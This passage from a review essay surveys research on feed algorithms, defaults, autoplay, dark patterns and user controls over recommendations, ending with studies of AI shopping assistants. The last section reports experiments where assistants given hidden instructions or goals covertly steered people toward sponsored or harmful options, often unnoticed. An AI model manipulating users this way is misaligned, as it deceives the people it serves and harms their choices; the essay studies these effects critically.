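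The new follows on X are harder to judge. People chose those accounts themselves and could unfollow them at any time, which suggests that they wanted to hear more. But they chose from what the algorithm had shown them, and the accounts they followed kept shaping their feeds after the algorithm was turned off. European law gives users of the largest platforms a right to switch to a feed without profiling, but by the time these users switch, the algorithm has already influenced whom they follow. Reviewing the accounts they follow might change what they see more than changing the setting would.

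## How far do defaults, autoplay and dark patterns steer users?

A default setting stays in place until the user changes it, just as an account she followed years ago stays in her feed until she removes it. Defaults, autoplay, notifications and the buttons for declining are part of the interface around the recommendations. They can affect how long people watch and what they agree to, even if the ranking stays the same.

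### How each device works

Defaults work partly because changing a setting takes effort, and many people put it off or don't know that the setting exists. People may also treat a default as advice, assuming that the company preselected the option that suits most users. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) reports that organ donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher in European countries that register everyone by default than in countries where people have to sign up. That gap shows how many people leave a default alone, but not how many of them would have chosen it.

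Autoplay and endless scrolling remove stopping points. The end of an episode is a natural moment to decide whether to watch another, but on Netflix the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes, so continuing is the default. The feed on a short-video app never ends, although the user has to swipe to get each new video, which could be seen as a small act of consent.

Notifications bring people back to an app after they have stopped using it. A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app, and resets to zero if they miss a day. Someone with a 200-day streak may open the app to keep the streak going, even if there is nothing they want to see.

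False scarcity, such as an untrue "only one left" label, hurries people into deciding. Obstructed refusal makes saying no take longer than saying yes, for instance by adding screens, so some people who meant to refuse give up, even if nothing they were told was false.

### How large are the effects of nudges?

Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications on nudges, including defaults, labels and reminders. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, corrected from the 0.45 they first published. At that size, the middle person in the nudged group would score higher than about 67% of the people who were not nudged. Defaults had the largest average effect of the nine techniques, at 0.62. They also estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

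These averages are too high if researchers and journals tend to publish successes and not failures, which is known as publication bias. Small trials make the problem worse. Suppose a reminder letter raises the share of people who renew a permit from 17% to 18.4%, a true effect of 1.4 percentage points. Many teams test the letter, and only those that find a statistically significant increase publish. The table shows roughly what journal readers would see.

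| | 484 people per group | 10,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest measured increase that counts as significant | 4.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Share of trials that reach it | 8% | 74% |
| Average increase in those trials | 5.9 points | 1.6 points |

A trial with small groups can reach significance only if chance has greatly exaggerated the effect. The literature would overstate the letter's effect fourfold even if every published trial were honest and competently run.

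Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias in their own data. When they assumed the bias was severe, the average effect fell to 0.08, but they thought the data only partly supported that assumption. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same results by combining several models of publication bias and giving more weight to those that fit the data better. They found an average effect of 0.04, or 0.11 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. Nudges that provide information had no effect on average, and reminders and similar help had almost none.

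For changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43. This category is the most relevant to platforms, and the interval is consistent with anything from no average effect to a substantial one.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided selective publication by obtaining the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies. In 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to the kinds of nudge tested. For example, academics more often dealt with people in person, while the government teams mostly sent letters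 and emails.

The 2020 working paper, also titled *RCTs to Scale*, gives the sample sizes used in the table above. The median group had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones. The paper estimates that researchers write up and publish only about one in ten trials without significant results. Its analysis left out default changes, which the government teams could rarely make. The figure of 1.4 points is therefore a good estimate for official letters, but it doesn't show what happens when a company switches autoplay on for everyone.

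Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a conclusion like Maier's for nudges meant to help the climate. But Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that an average near zero can hide many real effects. The correction models assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero means that about half of all nudges backfire, yet 91% of the published results are positive. Under these models, the mismatch implies a large number of unpublished failures. It is also possible that most nudges do almost nothing, a few work well, and backfiring is rare. The published results alone can't show which explanation is right.

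Replication Index calculates that even in the corrected models, the effects that go in the intended direction average between 0.26 and 0.44. This offers limited reassurance because an average of only positive effects is always positive, and someone choosing a nudge in advance doesn't know whether its effect will be one of them. A more useful estimate is that about 72% of the significant positive findings would be significant again in an exact repetition, which suggests that many of them are real.

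The pooled studies also differ so much that a single average is hard to interpret. The largest effect, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a study of a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days, which may not even count as a nudge. Everyone who finished the dish got the same score, which made the standard deviation very small and inflated the effect. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8 standard deviations.

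For platforms, the average effect of nudges matters less than how much their effects vary. A city council that sends one letter should expect roughly the average effect, but a company that tests 40 versions of a screen on its own users can keep the best one, so it does not need most nudges to work. Luck will account for part of the best result, but only a small part when each test includes millions of users.

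### Making it harder to say no

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on large samples that matched the American adult population, in experiments that Strahilevitz (2022) summarises in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. After participants answered questions about privacy, the researchers falsely told them that they were highly concerned about it and that they had been signed up for a data protection plan with a monthly fee after a free trial. The researchers explained the deception at the end.

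One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. They chose between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and those who picked "Other options" had to state that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. A third group saw the same two screens, but people who still refused then had to get through up to three pages of information, each with a ten-second countdown, and a final prompt asking them to confirm.

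| | Plain choice | Mild dark patterns | Aggressive dark patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, if people who quit count as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Mild dark patterns more than doubled acceptance in the survey and made hardly anyone angrier. Aggressive ones raised acceptance further but led 11% of participants to quit the survey, compared with 1.5% for the mild ones. Strahilevitz therefore considers mild dark patterns more insidious, since a company that uses them loses few customers.

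The second experiment had 3,777 participants and varied the designs separately. One design used a trick question: "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of the people who saw it answered yes and so accepted the plan, but only half of those knew they had accepted it. The price made no measurable difference. About 20% of participants accepted at $8.99 a month and 17% at $38.99.

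Less educated people were more susceptible to dark patterns. Dark patterns raised acceptance of the plan from 7.2% to 17.8% among participants with no more than a high school diploma, and from 17.8% to 22% among those with a degree. The less educated group was therefore more reluctant to accept when the choice was plain, and dark patterns overcame much of that reluctance. In the first experiment, the link with education held after adjusting for income and other characteristics for the mild version but not for the aggressive one, apparently because several pages of obstruction wore down graduates too.

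Participants thought the offer was real, so these results are more convincing than those of experiments with imaginary purchases. But each participant made only one decision about one unfamiliar product, and nearly three quarters in the second experiment said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Strahilevitz suspects that far fewer would have done so. The results are also weak evidence about feeds, where a platform usually profits from many small decisions not to leave rather than from a single "yes".

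### Switching off autoplay and slowing the scroll

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) directly tests how autoplay, which removes the stopping point between episodes, affects viewing. The researchers recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States who had never turned autoplay off, and randomly assigned half of them to turn it off for 10 to 17 days. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, so the results don't depend on memory.

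Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by nearly 18 minutes. Before the study, participants had watched for about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. The pause between videos grew by 24 seconds, which was apparently long enough for some people to decide to stop. The time between sessions did not measurably change, so there was no sign that people came back sooner to make up for the lost viewing.

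Both groups watched more during the study than before it, perhaps because taking part reminded them of Netflix. The 21 minutes is how much more viewing rose in one group than in the other. With only 38 people in each group, a few heavy viewers could change this difference considerably. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people would get used to pressing the button.

It is also unclear how much of the lost viewing anyone would miss. Before the study, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Yet 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Afterwards, without having seen the results, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. Some wanted the convenience, while one expressed inertia,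 saying "I like putting things back like they were".

Endless feeds have no episodes, so researchers have to add stopping points. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) did this with an app that 104 people installed for a week. After 15 minutes of scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts, the app randomly showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the picture gradually harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more. The last two built up over three and a half minutes.

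People stopped scrolling soonest after the pop-up, but the other two designs were bound to take longer because they started gently. People who kept scrolling after the pop-up soon rated it worse, while ratings of the fading picture held steady. Impulsive people responded best to the pop-up, while the type of interruption made little difference for people with low impulsivity. Every participant was interrupted in some way, so the study can compare the three designs but cannot show how much any of them reduced total viewing.

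Sleepiness also matters. *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025), an earlier week-long study of 72 users, found that sleepy people were more willing to accept an interruption but less likely to act on it. For example, a sleepy user might not mind a pop-up suggesting that they stop, but keep scrolling anyway.

Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) tested stronger friction in *Design Frictions on Social Media* by making people react to each post before they could see the next. The 30 participants remembered the posts better than when they could scroll freely, but most found the design frustrating. The only platform to introduce this design would probably lose users to its competitors.

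### Nudges that people know about

The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports evidence that telling people about a nudge does not change how strongly it affects them, though the effect does depend on whether they already wanted the option it favours. This suggests that nudges also work on people who notice them, so disclosure alone would not be enough to protect people.

Autoplay is awkward for accounts of manipulation that require the influence to be hidden, such as that of Susser and colleagues. Suppose Netflix added a line to the screen saying, "We start the next episode automatically because people watch more that way." The influence would no longer be hidden, so on their account it would not be manipulation, yet people might watch just as much as before. On Klenk's account, the verdict would be the same with or without the line, because the company would still be indifferent to viewers'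 reasons.

Susser and colleagues reasonably reply that there may be little to complain about if disclosed nudges mainly move people towards what they already wanted. This reply suits a default that spares people the trouble of choosing what they would have chosen anyway. It is weaker for obstructed refusal. Participants in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment could see that countdown screens were delaying them, but they felt less free as a result and more of them gave in. Disclosure does not relieve that pressure. The trick question, by contrast, misled people, since half of those who accepted didn't know what they had done.

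What a company discloses probably matters too. Telling people that an option is preselected adds little to what they can already see. If the company also says it preselected the option because it earns more that way, people no longer have a reason to treat the default as advice, though inertia can still keep them from changing it. Knowing about dark patterns in general may not help much either. *Designed to Deceive*, a University of Chicago article on later work by Strahilevitz and others, is subtitled "Why knowledge isn't enough to beat dark patterns".

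### Who picks the default, and for whom

A company has to set defaults, just as it has to put a feed in some order, and asking everyone about every setting would be tiresome. Autoplay also serves some people well by saving them from having to start each episode themselves. Participants in the Netflix experiment used the service to fall asleep or as background noise while crocheting, and one played *Pup Academy* for the dog.

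None of this explains why a default should be hard to change. Netflix let people turn autoplay off from 2020, but only in the account settings on its website, while 92% of the participants usually watched on a television. Autoplay by default serves Netflix's interest in longer viewing, whether or not it also serves the viewer.

Strahilevitz proposes a principle of symmetry for judging such designs. If a company asks "Are you sure?" when people refuse, it should ask the same when they accept. If it keeps prompting people who turned location tracking off to turn it on, it should prompt people who left it on just as often to turn it off. He allows exceptions, since a company may reasonably make an option hard to find if hardly anyone wants it. The principle's advantage is that an outsider can check it by counting clicks, without knowing what the designers intended. It works less well for autoplay,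 where the two options are inherently unequal because one of them is to do nothing.

An experiment could show whether a default serves users or only the company. Netflix could start a random half of new subscribers with autoplay on and the rest with it off, put the switch on the playback screen, and check the settings after three months. If 80% of both groups had autoplay on, that would be good evidence that most people want it. If 80% of each group still had their original setting, the default would be determining the setting for most of them, and Netflix could not cite the number of people who use autoplay as proof that they like it.

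## Do settings and explanations give users control over recommendations?

Someone who turns off autoplay on Netflix can see at once that the next episode no longer starts by itself. Most controls over a feed are harder to check. If a user presses "Not interested" on a cooking video, tomorrow's feed will differ from today's, but it would have changed anyway, so she can't tell whether the button had any effect.

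A control gives people substantial power over their recommendations only if they find it, it changes the feed in the way they asked, and the change lasts at least until they change their minds.

### Finding the button

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube. About 44% did not know about the "Not interested" button, although it is in the menu of every recommendation on the home page. Only 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel", while 94% knew about the dislike button.

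People who knew about the more specific buttons generally used them. Of those who had received unwanted recommendations and knew about "Not interested", 83% had used it to get rid of them. Lack of awareness therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than lack of interest, at least for this button.

TikTok's version is harder to find. Users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

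### Does the feed change?

Two studies tested the same YouTube buttons in different ways. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation study, used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background. The volunteer's randomly assigned group determined which one. The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected one.

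Liu and colleagues instead ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or atheism that criticises religion, and then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic using a single method. The table compares the two sets of results and adds the share of survey respondents who knew about each button.

| Button | Knew about it | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) |
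|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 56% | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 51% | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 94% | 12% | 30% or 45% |

The two figures for "dislike" are for disliking newly recommended videos and videos the account had already watched.

The studies' results differ most for the "Not interested" button. The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly on a single topic and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers clicked it on whatever annoyed them and then kept using YouTube, perhaps watching videos much like the ones they had rejected. The 88% from the automated accounts is therefore closer to what the button can do for a very persistent user, and Mozilla's 11% is closer to what it did for ordinary users. Mozilla called the overall effect of the controls "meager".

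Both figures have weaknesses. Mozilla was campaigning for better controls, and its volunteers had chosen to help investigate YouTube. The automated accounts' results come from only 50 recommendations for each combination of topic and method. For example, pressing "Not interested" cut the number of videos about atheism from 21 out of 50 to one.

"Don't recommend channel" almost eliminated the blocked channels from the home page, but between 16% and 24% of recommendations were still videos on the same topic from other channels. People who had used the buttons rated this one the most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for "Not interested". Their ratings fit Mozilla's results better than they fit the results from the automated accounts.

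No method measurably changed the recommendations beside a video while it played. This may be less of a failure than it seems, because the researchers always collected those recommendations beside a video on the unwanted topic, where YouTube had an obvious reason to suggest more of the same.

Kaplan and colleagues found that TikTok's "Not interested" button also works for a user who keeps pressing it. They developed a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could treat identical accounts differently and compare the results. In one test, they copied an account that had watched cooking videos. Cooking then made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that marked each cooking video "Not interested". The last figure was not measurably different from the share on a new account with no history. The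 copies that used the button had watched each video before rejecting it, so the button affected the feed more than the viewing did.

In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced content on the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten, with no clear difference in the other five. The automated accounts also never developed a new interest to replace the old one, as a person might. Results like these can become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports poor reproducibility and short-term validity in earlier audits of the platform.

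### Does the change last?

In December 2021, a volunteer in Mozilla's study tried to get rid of a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough every week. Similar medical horror stories were still appearing three months later. Another participant told Mozilla that "eventually it always comes back".

Kaplan and colleagues tested what happens when a user starts watching a rejected topic again. After each account had signalled disinterest for 200 videos, one copy resumed watching the topic while its twin kept rejecting it. They counted a relapse if the first copy then received significantly more videos on the topic. Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs when the accounts had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 when they had pressed "Not interested".

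A relapse may be what the user wants. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed her mind, and would be annoyed if the app ignored this. But someone who is trying to stop gambling may watch a betting clip in a weak moment, and would want her earlier instruction to count for more. The app records the same behaviour in both cases. It could ask the user whether she has changed her mind, or let her mark some instructions as permanent. The experiment can't show whether rejected topics return by themselves, because every account that stopped pressing the button also started watching.

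Some effects of past recommendations last longer than the user wants. On X, for example, people kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to after they switched it off. A control can also have lasting effects that nobody intended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign, meant to reduce late-night use, raised it by 14.75%. The effects persisted for weeks after the experiment. Luo's explanation is that users' responses to the campaign revealed a strong demand for the content it promoted, and the recommender learned from those responses. A platform that tests a control only while it is running could miss such lasting effects.

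### Could any action bring up a given item?

Audits of buttons test particular actions, while Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, ask whether anything a user could do would bring a given item into her recommendations. If so, the item is "reachable" for her. They define a user's recourse as the percentage of items she has not seen that she can reach, and a system's availability as the percentage of all items that at least one user can reach.

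Suppose a streaming service describes each of four films with two numbers, one for action and one for romance. It describes each viewer with two numbers as well, for how much she likes action and romance. To predict her rating of a film, it multiplies the two action numbers, multiplies the two romance numbers and adds the results. It then recommends the film with the highest predicted rating.

| Viewer's taste (action, romance) | *Chase* (5, 0) | *Wedding* (0, 5) | *Glaciers* (0, 0) | *Getaway* (2, 2) |
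|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves action (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Likes both (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Dislikes both (−0.5, −0.5) | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | −2 |

*Getaway*, a romantic thriller, never comes first for any viewer, whatever ratings she gives, even if she likes action and romance equally. Its prediction is always 40% of the prediction for *Chase* plus 40% of that for *Wedding* plus 20% of that for *Glaciers*, and a weighted average can't be higher than the highest number in it.

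If *Getaway* had the numbers (3, 3) instead, it would score 3 for the viewer who likes both and come first. But a viewer who has rated only pure action films still couldn't reach it. Her ratings contain no evidence about romance, so the system leaves her number for romance at zero. If her number for action is positive, *Chase* beats *Getaway* 5 to 3. If it is negative, *Wedding* and *Glaciers* tie at zero, and *Getaway* scores below zero. To reach *Getaway*, she would have to rate a romance first, but the service won't recommend one as long as her number for action is positive.

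Real services recommend more than one item at a time and describe each item with many more numbers. Dean and colleagues tested models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from MovieLens. With 16 numbers per film, they could confirm that about 60% of films were reachable for users who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% were. These are minimum estimates, because the method can miss some reachable films. The films they could not confirm as reachable tended to be less popular. If a system never recommends those films, they will collect fewer ratings, which could make them even harder to reach.

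More detailed models do not always give users more control. They let people with long histories reach more films by changing their old ratings, but people who could only rate five new recommendations could reach more films with simpler models. Choosing those five at random also gave users slightly more control than choosing the five with the highest predicted ratings. A service could therefore increase its users' control by sometimes showing them things it doesn't expect them to like.

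Reachability is an upper limit on control, because a film counts as reachable even if the viewer would have to give false ratings to a dozen others and has no way of knowing which ones. Dean and colleagues therefore also measure how far her ratings would have to move from her existing or predicted ones. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extend the idea to systems that choose partly at random. They calculate the highest probability of being recommended that a user's actions could give an item. They argue that a system can make more items reachable without becoming less accurate.

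### Behaving for the algorithm

Many people already act in ways that misrepresent their tastes to get better recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a music player and 657 participants. Before a five-minute listening session, the researchers told one group that the system would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long people listened. All the songs came at random from the same collection.

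The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, and the second only 6.4. A third group received no such information and fell in between. The researchers hadn't mentioned likes to the second group, so its members seem to have decided for themselves that likes no longer mattered much, rather than simply following the instructions.

The researchers also told a random half of participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They gave the system more information, and apparently listened to less music they enjoyed as a result.

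In a survey afterwards, about 47% described doing something similar on real platforms. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied a good deal between attempts. Some participants avoided liking songs they enjoyed, for fear of getting too many like them. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing more punk.

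Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found the same habit of using ordinary actions, such as clicking or skipping, to send messages to the system. They call this "intentional implicit feedback". People used it especially to make their feeds more varied, while they used buttons such as "Not interested" mainly to remove inappropriate content and make recommendations more relevant.

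These habits show that people want to influence their feeds and think they can. But Cen and colleagues did not test whether strategic users got better recommendations, and real platforms rarely explain which signals matter most. These habits also make engagement harder to interpret. If a new algorithm gets more likes, its users may be happier, or they may be working harder to correct it.

### Asking people while they watch

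Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, takes over some of this work. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts" or "video games". While they watch, Compass suggests new preferences and asks whether borderline videos fit the ones they already have. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match something the user wanted more of, it searches for suitable videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube's recommender will offer more like them. It can also insert videos directly and remove unwanted ones before they appear.

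Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people for ten days. Eight used the full system, and the other seven used a version without the prompts or the continuous adjustment. Those seven had to open a separate page to update their preferences and press a button to reapply them.

| | Compass | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching what users wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
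| Preference refinements per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Background simulations per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The seven people in the comparison group made only one refinement in total, and one person forgot that the system existed. Compass users made 73 of their 92 refinements in the feed, without opening the preferences page. This is good evidence that people adjust a control more often if it appears where they need it, which is the first of the three tests.

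The Compass study is weaker evidence about the size of the benefit. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, mainly sought people aged 18 to 24, and assigned them alternately to the two groups instead of at random. Each person had up to five 30-minute sessions on a computer, and the researchers asked them not to use their usual YouTube account at other times. The groups were so small that one or two unusual people could shift the averages noticeably. Compass feeds matched users' wishes well from the start and then stayed level while the comparison group's feeds were catching up, so a longer study might find a smaller gap. Compass made no significant difference to how much content people saw that they had asked to avoid.

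The results also don't show how much the prompts to reflect improved the feeds. Compass ran more simulations and inserted 107 videos directly, so the feeds would probably have improved somewhat even if nobody had refined a preference. As an outside program, Compass had to simulate watching videos on its users' behalf. YouTube could read written preferences directly and wouldn't have to guess which likes were real.

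### Describing a feed in words

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users build their own feeds and share them. Tens of thousands of custom feeds are available, some with tens of thousands of users, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. But Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of people on platforms with custom feeds ever build one. This may not matter much if the others can choose among existing feeds, though their options then depend on what the builders wanted.

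*Social Media Feed Elicitation* attributes part of the difficulty to an "articulation gap". People know they want funny posts or research news but don't foresee the decisions this involves, such as how much sarcasm to allow or whether to include work from neighbouring fields. In the study's interviews, a language model asks about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then the qualities that make a post useful or unwelcome. The model turns the answers into a written description, which another program uses to rank Bluesky posts.

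All 400 participants first described a feed on their own, and the interviews helped most when that description left out the person's more unusual wishes. But participants judged samples of posts rather than using the feeds for months.

In late 2025 and early 2026, large platforms began to let users adjust their recommendations in writing. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lists the topics inferred from a person's use of Reels, its short videos, and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can adjust their feed for three days by publishing a post that begins "Dear Algo" and describes what they want.

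Users can write requests that are too specific for a button, such as "football, but no transfer rumours". Written requests need the same three tests as older controls. Researchers could copy an account, as Kaplan and colleagues did, enter a request on only one copy, and compare the two feeds the next day and a month later. A request that expires after three days suits someone following a tournament, but does little for someone who never wants to see another diet video.

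### Knowing without being able to act

A user can learn from an explanation why she sees a post and still be unable to change what she is shown. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "information asymmetry", where users can't see how a system works, from "power asymmetry", where they can't influence it. "Why you see this" notices on platforms such as Facebook and TikTok only partly address information asymmetry, because they list broad categories of data without showing how much each contributed or how changing a setting would alter the result.

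A notice telling Farah, the woman in Brown's example, that her feed was based on her neighbourhood would not have changed the feed. To change it, she would also have needed a way to make the system ignore her location.

Wu and colleagues designed a mock-up that combines settings with explanations. Users can set how much weight the system gives to five kinds of data, including demographics, searches and friends' activity. A coloured icon on each recommendation shows which kind contributed most, and a diary records how users' actions changed what they saw. Someone who turns down "demographics" should see fewer icons in the colour for that data.

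The 19 people who tried the mock-up said it helped them understand how their actions affected recommendations. But its sliders weren't connected to a working recommender, so the interviews can show that people like such a design and find it clear, but not that it gives them control. In a real system, the icons would help users notice when a slider did nothing, but only if the icons were accurate, which an outside auditor would have to check.

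### Who should do the work?

Critics object that user controls shift a burden from companies to users. A platform chooses a ranking that serves its own interests, adds a page of settings, and can then blame anyone who dislikes the feed for not changing the settings. People open these apps to relax, often when they are tired, and the audits suggest that getting rid of one topic can take dozens of clicks.

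The YouTube figures allow a rough estimate of how much "Not interested" reduces unwanted recommendations. If 56% of people know about the button and 83% of those use it, it can help about 46% of people. If it removes 88% of unwanted recommendations for each of them, the total across all users falls by about 41%. If it removes 11%, the total falls by only about 5%. The calculation combines different groups of people and different measures, but it shows how a button that works well in a test can leave most unwanted recommendations in place. For the same reason, a law that requires platforms to offer a control does not ensure that people benefit from it.

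The objection is a good reason not to judge a platform by its settings page alone, but it doesn't justify removing the settings. Without them, the company would make every decision itself, and no default could suit both someone who loves cooking videos and someone recovering from an eating disorder who can't bear them. A control that few people use is still worthwhile if it matters a great deal to those who need it.

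Companies can also reduce the work by putting controls in the feed, applying one instruction to a whole topic, and keeping it in force until the user withdraws it. Prompts like those in Compass save people from remembering their settings, but they also interrupt people, and a company could use them to collect more data or to nag people into loosening a limit. Ready-made feeds take even less effort, since a user can pick one from a charity, a newspaper or a friend whose judgement she trusts.

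To find out who gets the most unwanted recommendations, a platform could ask a random sample of users which recent recommendations they didn't want, and compare those who have changed their settings with those who never have. The two groups will differ in other ways, so the platform should also offer help with settings to some users at random. If that help greatly reduces unwanted recommendations, the existing controls are too hard to use without it.

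## What happens to choice when an AI assistant recommends or buys?

A request such as "football, but no transfer rumours" still produces a feed, and the user can scroll past anything she dislikes. An AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that answers in conversation, may reply to a shopping question with only one or two suggestions. An agent acts for the user, for instance by comparing shops and paying, so she may not see what it chose until the parcel arrives.

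People already use AI assistants to get recommendations and make purchases. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45% of American consumers research products with generative AI, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) names ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw as assistants to which people can delegate tasks such as online purchases. OpenAI had begun to put advertisements into ChatGPT by April 2026, according to *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

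### One answer in place of a list

A shopper who distrusts the top results on a hotel site can look further down the list. If she distrusts an assistant's answer, she can ask again, but the same assistant replies. Outsiders also have no fixed ranking to inspect, because the next person to ask may get different products and different reasons.

Assistants can also tailor their reasons to the person. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) see this as the main difference between assistants and rankings or advertisements. In one of their test conversations, a reader who liked fantasy and crime novels asked about two books by Haruki Murakami. The assistant had instructions to favour the more realistic book, so it praised the reader's "adventurous spirit" and recommended that one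 as a change from their usual reading.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that an assistant can put the best option first and still lead a shopper to switch to a worse one by displaying other options beside it. Suppose an $80 pair of headphones suits a shopper best. If the assistant also shows a $110 pair with better sound, she may start to care about sound quality and choose that pair, even though she would never have noticed the difference at home.

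The questions an assistant asks can also affect what a shopper ends up with. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes two pairs of headphones with equally good batteries. One pair is more comfortable, and the other is better in a second respect. An assistant asks two simulated shoppers whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both truthfully answer comfort. But one cares most about comfort and the other about the quality the question left out, so they need different headphones, and nobody reading the conversation could tell which shopper needs which pair.

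Li tested this by having a recent OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol, question simulated shoppers. A separate recommender, which was not told who the sponsor was, then chose a product. After neutral questions, it picked the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). The figure was the same when the questioner was told that the platform would benefit from one product but that it should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the questioner was explicitly ordered to avoid asking about the rival's main strength. The test was small and simulated, but it shows that a company could influence a purchase without interfering with the final recommendation step.

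### Can assistants steer people without their noticing?

Werner and colleagues gave 528 people in Britain ten minutes to discuss two Murakami novels with an assistant built on GPT-4. Its instructions favoured one book for half the participants and the other book for the rest. Reversing the instructions changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The researchers had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, but 39% noticed no steering. People who noticed the steering were still influenced by it.

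The 36% figure compares steering in one direction with steering in the other. Results with a neutral assistant would presumably fall in between, so steering probably shifted choices by an average of closer to 18 percentage points from neutral. Participants also didn't buy anything, and the researchers deliberately chose two similar books.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied advice that was bad for the person receiving it. The 233 participants considered invented situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some assistants tried to help, while others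 had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option.

In the emotional situations, 42% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option after a conversation with a manipulative assistant, compared with 13% after a neutral one. In the shopping situations, about 60% shifted with a manipulative assistant. The paper gives both 28% and 36% for the neutral one, but the gap is large either way. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics made little difference to these rates, so a company would not need expertise in manipulation to get these results.

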